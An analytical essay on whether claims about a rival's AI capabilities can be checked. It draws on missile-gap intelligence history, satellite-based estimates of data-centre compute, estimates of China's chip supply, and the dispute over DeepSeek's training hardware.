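# When AI capability claims cannot be checked: secret computing power and unreleased models

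## Why a rival's capabilities are usually easier to check than its intentions

Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) often depends on what people believe about a rival, which may be another state, as with the United States and China, or a company in the same market. A capability claim is a statement about what the rival has or can do, such as what chips and AI models it has and how well the models perform. An intention claim is a statement about what the rival wants, plans or fears, including how much risk it will accept. Analysts of war and diplomacy have long treated capability claims as easier to check.

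A claim is checkable when an identifiable party could run a test whose result might count against it. Suppose a politician says that a rival government has 100,000 advanced AI chips and doesn't care whether AI ends in catastrophe. Counting the chips would test the first claim, but it is hard to think of a test for the second. The rival's leaders could give speeches on safety, fund safety research, or even sign a treaty, and someone convinced of their indifference could dismiss it all as public relations. Halting a valuable project would be stronger evidence that they care, but leaders halt projects for many reasons.

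Even with a chip count, it is easier to confirm a claim than to refute it. If a rival claims to have at least 100,000 chips, an observer who finds that many has the evidence needed and can stop looking. Finding only 20,000 doesn't refute the claim yet, because the rest may be hidden. The observer would also need an upper bound on the total, which requires some reason to think that the search missed few chips.

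### Why intentions resist checking

In *The Gathering Storm*, a lecture on China's rise, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2010) gives the traditional argument that military capabilities are things "we can see and count", whereas intentions are in the minds of decision makers, who sometimes lie. Rosato (2015), in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, adds that even in a democracy only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they want to keep those plans secret. Rosato also notes that an aggressor may pose as peaceful to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may pose as aggressive to deter attack. More recently, Vladimir Putin told the German chancellor that he would pull back troops, days before he invaded Ukraine (Bick and Potter, 2026, *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global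 Order*).

Intentions can also change much faster than capabilities such as the size of an army. Harold Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a secret CIA essay of the 1950s, described how the US Army came to teach a "capabilities doctrine" after the First World War. Until then, intelligence officers had tried to guess the enemy's mission and work out his moves from it. Under the new doctrine, they were to list what the enemy could do, and the commander was to weigh his plans against everything on the list. To argue for this approach, one instructor cited a German general who had changed his mind four times in a single day and issued three different orders.

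Intentions are usually harder to check than capabilities, but they are not unknowable, and Kehm thought the doctrine went too far. He argued that a nation's past actions, economy and internal politics shape what it intends, and that outsiders can observe them. Bick and Potter want American intelligence to take leaders' words more seriously, because leaders who lie about next week's troop movements are often candid for years about their ultimate aims. Other scholars rely on costly signals, meaning actions that a state with hostile plans would lose too much by faking. Two theorists of such signals were among those who replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

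### What agencies and leaders look at

Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied which signs officials use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

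Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence organisations inferred intentions largely from military inventories. The British Chiefs of Staff rarely discussed German aims, but when they did, they reasoned from the pace of rearmament. Late in 1937 they reported that German generals were unlikely to think their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo attributes this habit partly to bureaucracy, since agencies spend most of their effort tracking arsenals and so know most about them. Another reason is that deployed forces are hard to conceal. She quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who notes that they live in identifiable garrisons, have to exercise from time to time, and come in large numbers.

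Leaders instead judged intentions from personal impressions of their counterparts, including tone of voice, mannerisms and mood. Neville Chamberlain relied on his impressions of Hitler, and private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's mind about the Soviet Union. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw Gorbachev make the same major concessions but did not revise his view. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, recalled that when he briefed Carter, he had to bear in mind that the president had met the Soviet leader and he had not.

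Yarhi-Milo's study shows that claims about intentions do little to constrain the people who argue about them, since officials who watched the same behaviour drew opposite conclusions and kept to them. It cannot show that counting works better than personal impressions, because she did not examine who judged correctly. She also found that American estimates were circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used the estimated forces to infer Soviet intentions. Where that happens, a capability claim rests partly on assumptions about intentions.

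The "missile gap" is an example of such a circle and of how one can break. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American agencies expected it to build intercontinental missiles fast, and in February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz wrote that the agencies had little direct evidence of deployment. They relied partly on how valuable they thought such missiles were to Soviet strategy, and they refused to conclude from the lack of firm evidence that there were no missiles. In 1961 they identified deployment sites for the first time, and that September they cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that proved somewhat high. Air Force intelligence had dissented, estimating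 about 50.

So a badly inflated claim about capabilities lasted more than three years, but was discredited within months once it could be checked. The matching claim about intentions was never tested this way. In 2010, Mearsheimer wrote that experts still had not agreed on whether the Soviet Union was bent on dominating Eurasia.

### Four links in an AI capability claim

In February 1961, before the missile estimate was corrected, the CIA's Sherman Kent drafted a briefing that separated two parts of it. He thought the agencies had fairly firm evidence about the missile's range and performance, because they could monitor Soviet test flights. The evidence about how many missiles the Soviets had built and deployed was fragmentary. A capability claim can be well supported in one part and weakly supported in another, and AI claims have more parts than most. "They are ahead of us in AI" combines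 four things: the chips a rival owns, what it uses them for, the resulting model, and how well that model performs.

**Chips owned.** Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and by extension the chips that supply it. Because chips differ, researchers add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the compute of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert a chip, the research group Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second by the figure for the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e. The group works mostly from company earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

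Outsiders can sometimes check a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a data centre in Inner Mongolia through satellite images. It counts a building as running when the structure is complete and the images show the cooling fans moving; for one building, it also cites parked cars. It models the electrical power from the cooling equipment, then estimates the compute from the power and the likely chip types. It puts the site at about 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts by August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

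National totals are less reliable. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives another public estimate and expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible one of its own.

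Knowing who owns AI chips and where they are does not establish what they are used for. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use, and Google divides its own among research, products and cloud customers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can reach many of these machines remotely. A moving fan at a building in Inner Mongolia shows that the building is running, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates use by five leading developers, all of them American, drawing on financial filings and, where it can, on what the companies disclose about their power capacity. A state that wanted to hide a project would not disclose such information.

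A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Some frontier models are public. An unreleased model is one its developer keeps in-house, whether or not staff use it for their work. Outsiders may not know it exists.

**How well it performs.** Anyone with access to a released model can test it and publish the score. Before release, outsiders have to guess its performance from the earlier links, and they can guess badly. Bick and Potter cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose performance surprised American observers when the model came out in January 2025.

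Who could run the test varies from link to link:

| Link | The public | A spy agency | An invited inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Can estimate, from sales figures, customs records and satellite images | Can add informants and intercepted orders | Can count chips in the buildings the host opens |
| Use of the chips | Mostly depends on what the owner discloses | Can look for insiders, internal documents and patterns in power use | Can compare the operator's records with the machines |
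| Model produced | Learns of it on release or announcement | Needs a source inside or stolen files | Can examine the model and its training records |
| Performance | Can test a released model, not an unreleased one | Needs a stolen copy or internal test results | Can run its own tests, if the developer allows it |

The public can check less further down the table, unless the developer releases the model. The inspector can examine all four links, but only at sites the host has agreed to open.

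### From chips to training compute

One piece of arithmetic connects the chips to the model. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer spends on producing a model:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Peak speed is public. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* lists the H100's marketed rating as about 15,800, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing by 16, for the 16-bit operations common in training, gives just under 1,000 trillion (roughly 10^15) operations per second.

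Suppose, then, that the politician is right and the rival has 100,000 H100s, which is 10^5 chips. It runs them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

Applying the same assumptions to the whole Horinger site gives about 2.8 × 10^26. The satellite images do not show that Huawei has ever used the site for a single run of that kind.

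Outsiders can check some of the four inputs more easily than others. The number of chips comes from the first link and their speed from a specification sheet, but utilisation and duration belong to the second link, and only the operator knows them for certain. Halving either one halves the total. An outsider who knows only the number of chips can assume perfect utilisation and get a ceiling of 8.6 × 10^26 operations for the 100 days. The ceiling is valid only if the chip count is complete. If the count is a lower bound, as the Federal Reserve's staff say of the Chinese figures, the product is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The result also stops at the third link, because it measures how many operations went into a model, not how good the model is.

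The view that capabilities are easier to check than intentions developed around missiles and army divisions, which states could hide only for a time. Disputes over weapons that nobody could find, as in Iraq, have already challenged it. AI may challenge it at every stage at once, if a state conceals its chips, runs them for purposes no outsider can observe, and keeps the resulting model in-house. It is unclear whether the politician's claim about chips would then still be easier to check than the one about catastrophe.

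## The view that large AI capabilities cannot stay hidden

Hiding a frontier AI project would mean hiding several large things at once. A few suppliers make the chips, and outsiders can estimate how many they make. Tens of thousands of chips need a large building with heavy cooling and a strong power supply, all of which satellites can photograph. A developer that wants to earn money from a model has to let customers use it, and a rival can then pay to test it. A state might hide one of these things, but on this view it could not hide all of them for long, because any mismatch, such as chips that a factory made but nobody can find in a data centre, would give analysts a reason to look harder.

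### Few factories make the chips

Knowing what a country's factories can produce is enough to estimate the most chips it could make for itself, without finding where those chips are kept. Somala (2026), in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in compute is wider. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100e against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4% as much. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, and argues that even if the company increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

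Memory currently limits Huawei's production of AI chips. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's logic dies, would soon have enough capacity. But CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei has relied on foreign memory, of which Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024. Somala expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

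The estimate of 1.5 million chips adds up how many Huawei could make with each supply of memory it could get. About 430,000 would use the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 would use other smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 would use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would make nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, because Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of it.

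This is roughly an upper bound on Chinese production, but production could exceed it because half of Huawei's chips for 2026 avoid the HBM limit. Huawei redesigned a version of its newest chip around the slower memory, accepting bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. The bound also does not cover chips that China buys, smuggles or rents.

### From a satellite image to a number of chips

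Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group maps data centres for its public database. The work usually begins with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

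An AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but it has rows of cooling units with fans on top, lines of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits provide some of the details that images don't show. Diesel generators pollute, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the power of each. Some companies publish the figures themselves. Crusoe, which developed OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave information on its power capacity and chips in an annual report.

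Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it estimate a unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. Two formulas then lead from the cooling to the chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

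number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat removed from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. For this building, the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

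Estimating a site's chips from its power is less certain. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. With an overhead factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI derives from one of Nvidia's server designs, it holds about 57,000 chips. If each has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, roughly the figure for Nvidia's B200, the site has about 144,000 H100e. But Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Horinger site imply only 48,000 H100e per 100 megawatts. An analyst who knew the exact power but guessed the wrong chips could therefore misjudge the compute by a factor of three. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from who owns the site and what that company was buying at the time.

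For power alone, Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It tuned the cooling model partly on the same data it used to measure the errors, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar designs. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised was too high for a building of that size. Having several independent sources helps to catch such mistakes. For Abilene, the group has six, and their estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

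Images can also contradict what a company says about itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The builder may have meant something else by the phrase. The case is clearer in Memphis, where the AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

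Epoch AI's map of data centers has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. About a year later, on December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is a lot for a research group to find from mostly public sources, and a large intelligence agency can presumably find more. Still, about half of the known compute is at sites Epoch AI has not mapped. Coverage of China is thinner, with only three Chinese sites among the 86 in an earlier version, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. The 46% figure also depends on Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips companies have sold. Any chips missing from the sales figures would be missing from both the map and the total it is measured against.

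### What the images leave out

Some data centres are hard to recognise from the outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet Epoch AI notes that one such building can house tens of thousands of AI chips. The group expects the design to become less practical as chips run hotter. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large sites without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. The search of Madison County succeeded because someone had named the county. A government that controls its press and permit records could block many such tips. However, Epoch AI has also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft buildings in Ohio that it came across while looking for one of Meta's.

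Once a building is running, satellite images reveal little about who uses it or for what. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. According to people familiar with the plan, DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and has no current plan to train models on them. Satellite images would not reveal that intention or a later decision to use the chips for training.

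Outsiders can at least compare such a report with the supply figures. Somala estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 chips of this type in 2026, so DeepSeek's order would take half of them. The plan is possible but would be hard to carry out quickly, and TechNode notes that the schedule depends on Huawei's production. Information about how chips are used also leaks. DeepSeek once tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, and Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The failure became public even though neither company had much reason to advertise it.

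### Two counts of China's compute

If outsiders cannot find every building, they can still try to estimate a country's total. ChinaTalk did this twice in 2026, with different authors and methods. Aqib Zakaria counted supply, adding up the chips that China could have obtained by each route:

| Route | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
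| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI's data |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known sites |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (The companion article quotes it as 2.7 million.)

Nick Corvino started from demand, and asked how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. In the ChinaTalk article he estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services keep 237,000 H100e running at any moment. He assumed that chips installed for such work are busy 55% of the time, which implies 431,000 of them, and added 128,000 for training. That gives a minimum of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought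 are working at a given moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The agreement looks impressive. The second article came out a day after the first, but both authors say they compared numbers only after finishing their calculations. If so, neither adjusted his answer to fit the other's.

The second method could have given almost any answer of the right order of magnitude. Corvino gives a range of 10% to 30% for the 20% figure, based on conversations and what others have proposed, which moves the total from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because Corvino divided by 55% and sized the training cluster for machines that run four months a year. Counting only the chips at work would have given 237,000 for inference and an average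 of about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure.

The two totals may not measure the same thing. More than a third of the supply count is chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which don't belong in a fleet that China has bought. Without them, the supply count is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk takes as the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* provides a better cross-check. It uses customs records and finds that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. The two sources partly overlap because ChinaTalk took its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

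So the supply count has some outside support, and China seems unlikely to have ten times as many chips as Zakaria estimated. The demand count adds little because it starts from known or guessed workloads, so it could not reveal a secret project. Its own assumptions also imply that most of the country's chips are idle at any moment. Corvino acknowledges that military use leaves almost no public trace.

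### The missile gap as a precedent

The end of the "missile gap" is the best historical evidence that outsiders can correct a badly wrong estimate of a secretive state's forces. American analysts admitted in their inflated projection of February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian, 1960), that the critical feature was their own judgment of Soviet goals. By August 1960 they still could not positively identify one operational launch site. Their next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (Office of the Historian), gave three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, and the agencies disagreed about which was most accurate.

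That same month, the first successful mission of CORONA, an American spy satellite, returned photographs. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, these narrowed the uncertainty, but definitive proof that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of missiles came only from a mission in late 1961. The estimates fell in stages. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records the agencies' 1960 positions. On September 6, 1961, Cabell told the White House that the June figure was probably too high as well (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*).

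| Date of estimate | Soviet launchers in mid-1961 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Office of the Historian |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 | CIA |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Cabell |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force about 50) | State Department |

The midpoint of the official range fell by about 90% between the first and last rows. Photographs were one reason, but Gresham notes that the September estimate also drew on reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

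The agencies reached the new figure without searching the whole country. In September they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, as the State Department text shows. They knew what to look for because launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test range. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in unsuspected places, and had ruled out many suspected locations. The upper figure of 25 allowed for a few complexes they might have missed. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and in October 1963 they counted 105 to 120, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

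This case mainly involved disproving Soviet exaggerations of strength, which is different from uncovering a force that a state is trying to hide. But the September estimate also identified about 50 medium-range missile sites in the western Soviet Union, with some 200 launch pads, even though the Soviets had placed them in woods to screen them from the ground. Later in the 1960s, American forecasts tended to be too low, which the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up. Analysts could use satellites to count existing launchers, but they had to judge Soviet intentions to forecast how many more would be built.

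### Which AI sites resemble missile sites

Like those launch complexes, the largest AI data centres stay in one place, have a recognisable layout and take a long time to build. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and Epoch AI judged the first building to be running in June 2025, 20 months later. A satellite that passes over every few weeks would have many chances to detect such a project before it was finished. Analysts can learn what to look for by openly studying American data centres, as they did from the Soviet test range in 1961, though Chinese designs may differ.

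The resemblance is weaker for smaller sites. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, the 100,000 H100s in the politician's claim would need about 210 megawatts. More efficient chips, like those in the earlier example, would need only 70 megawatts to provide the same computing power. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss, so a rival with efficient chips might hide that much computing power in one inconspicuous building.

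Hiding enough computing power to compete with the leaders would be much harder. If Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, that centre has about 1.2 million H100e, and matching it would take about a dozen such buildings. If each building had an independent 20% chance of discovery, the probability that all twelve would stay hidden is 0.8^12, or about 7%. Assuming independence favours the view that they would be found, since a state that has learned to conceal one building can probably conceal the next in the same way. But a single informant might expose them all.

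Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its power capacity has doubled every ten. A hidden site of fixed size therefore falls further behind the leaders each month. But the two rates together imply that a megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much compute each year, so an inconspicuous building can hold increasing amounts of compute. A rival's project to overtake the leaders would probably have to be large enough to see, but one with a narrower military purpose might not.

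The comparison with missiles is weakest for chips rented abroad. A launcher in a Soviet forest was clearly Soviet, but a data centre in Malaysia may be easy to photograph and have all its permits, and still show no sign that its main customer is Chinese. By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips are the largest single part of China's compute. The four big American cloud companies all declined to tell the magazine what share of their machines serves Chinese firms.

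## The view that secrecy defeats capability claims as well

Satellite images and factory output mostly help check the first link in an AI capability claim, the chips a rival owns. On the opposing view, that is not enough, because a rival can hide each of the four links separately. It can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and it can conceal how it uses them. It can keep the finished model in-house, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with some of theirs, and keep the test results secret even if outsiders learn that the model exists.

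Even an accurate chip count leaves a developer's AI capabilities uncertain. It gives only a ceiling on training compute, and some developers get much more capability from each operation than others. These uncertainties multiply. If outsiders know the exact number of chips but know only that a training run lasted between 25 and 100 days, their estimate of its compute spans a factor of four. If they are also unsure of the developer's efficiency by a factor of ten, the combined range is a factor of 40.

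### What an exact chip count leaves open

Researchers combine compute and efficiency in a single quantity, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as follows:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given capability than it would with a baseline method. Better algorithms and better training data both increase the gain.

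Take the politician's rival again, with its 100-day training run of about 3.5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s. Suppose outsiders know all of this exactly, but not whether the rival's methods are ordinary, three times as efficient or ten times as efficient:

| Efficiency gain | Effective compute | Test score | Head start if methods improve 10× a year | Head start if methods improve 3× a year |
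|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 50% | None | None |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 59% | 6 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 69% | 1 year | 2 years |

The test scores are calculated for a model that would get 50% with ordinary methods. They use a result from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

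The two rates of improvement are rough. The Epoch AI post's author gives tenfold a year as a best guess, with an 80% interval of two to fifty, and found published estimates from 1.1 to 300. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and also got a median of about ten, but from so few cases that it calls the method quite unreliable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) inferred the slower rate from the falling price of running open models rather than from training.

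Gaps of this size occur between known models. Mertens and colleagues found that, within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Some of that gap may reflect specialisation or tuning rather than better methods.

The same study also gives a reason to take chip counts seriously. Among the very best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. All 809 models were public, so the study cannot rule out a secret breakthrough. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the argument seems sound to me as far as it goes. A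 rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods ten times as efficient to catch up, and would have to discover them with far fewer experiments.

### DeepSeek's disputed chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. R1 has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. By September, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Anyone could therefore test its performance, but outsiders could not agree on how many chips DeepSeek had.

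DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export rules. It is a version of the H100 with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. Many headlines treated this as the cost of the whole model.

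Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. About 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 H800s. Patel and colleagues put total server spending at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the headline figure.

Both figures could be right, because they answer different questions. The $5.576 million is what it would cost to rent chips for V3's final training. DeepSeek's report says explicitly that it excludes earlier research and experiments. The $1.6 billion is an estimate of what it cost to buy the servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer use for everything, including research, trading and answering users' questions. The stated training run fits either stock:

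2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

A company with 50,000 such chips could supply the same number of chip-hours in 56 hours, using less than 1% of its annual capacity. If DeepSeek's account is true, the company had at least 2,048 chips and may have had many more.

Outsiders could at least check whether the stated training run was plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Anyone can confirm the model's size from its weights, though they have to trust DeepSeek on how much text it used for training. They can't calculate from the model how many chips its developer owns.

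As a result, claims about DeepSeek's chips differed widely. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that he may have counted H100s, H800s and H20s together. The H20 is another version for China, with much less computing power. If so, DeepSeek's chips had far less computing power than 50,000 H100s. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that American officials later said DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

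In September 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them to prepare for R1. This added only a little to the public record, because Patel and colleagues had already reported that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of them in 2021, before the export restrictions. DeepSeek also said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 and that it had trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, those 80 hours would cost about $82,000, so the published total presumably includes other stages of the work.

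The dispute returned when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's chips for training. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concluded that the model probably still relied on Nvidia, and described DeepSeek as limited to chips of the H100's generation. Two months earlier, an American official had said that DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Yet people who could test V4 roughly agreed on how good it was. DeepSeek put it three to six months behind the best models, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind.

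### Secret state projects

There seems to be no public evidence that either the United States or China is running a secret state project to build a frontier model. Officials compare the American Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project, but the programme is public. The US government launched it in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. By July 2026 it had chosen 278 projects involving 342 organisations (Huxiu, *美国正式启动创世纪计划*, 2026). In 2024 a congressional commission had asked for something more ambitious, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task (The Washington Times, 2025). The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does have a classified annex (Singh, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, 2026), but the annex could cover many things other than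 a frontier model.

The Wire China finds no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and mainly want to spread AI through the economy. He does see a "Manhattan Project-like" effort in China, but its goal is to make chips domestically. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that AGI is a top priority of Communist Party planning, and cites a Beijing institute that the state set up to pursue it. Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Wuhan's AI Development*, describe other state-funded institutes trying to reach AGI with systems that learn by acting in real environments. If one of those methods worked without enormous training runs, a search for giant data centres could miss the project.

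All these analysts rely on public material, and they disagree more about what Chinese leaders want than about what anyone has built. The lack of evidence is some reason to doubt a project that would need a million chips, but much less reason to doubt a small one. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* notes that neither government, nor the companies under it, has an incentive to disclose progress or constraints, so outsiders often learn the true position only when a release like R1 reveals it.

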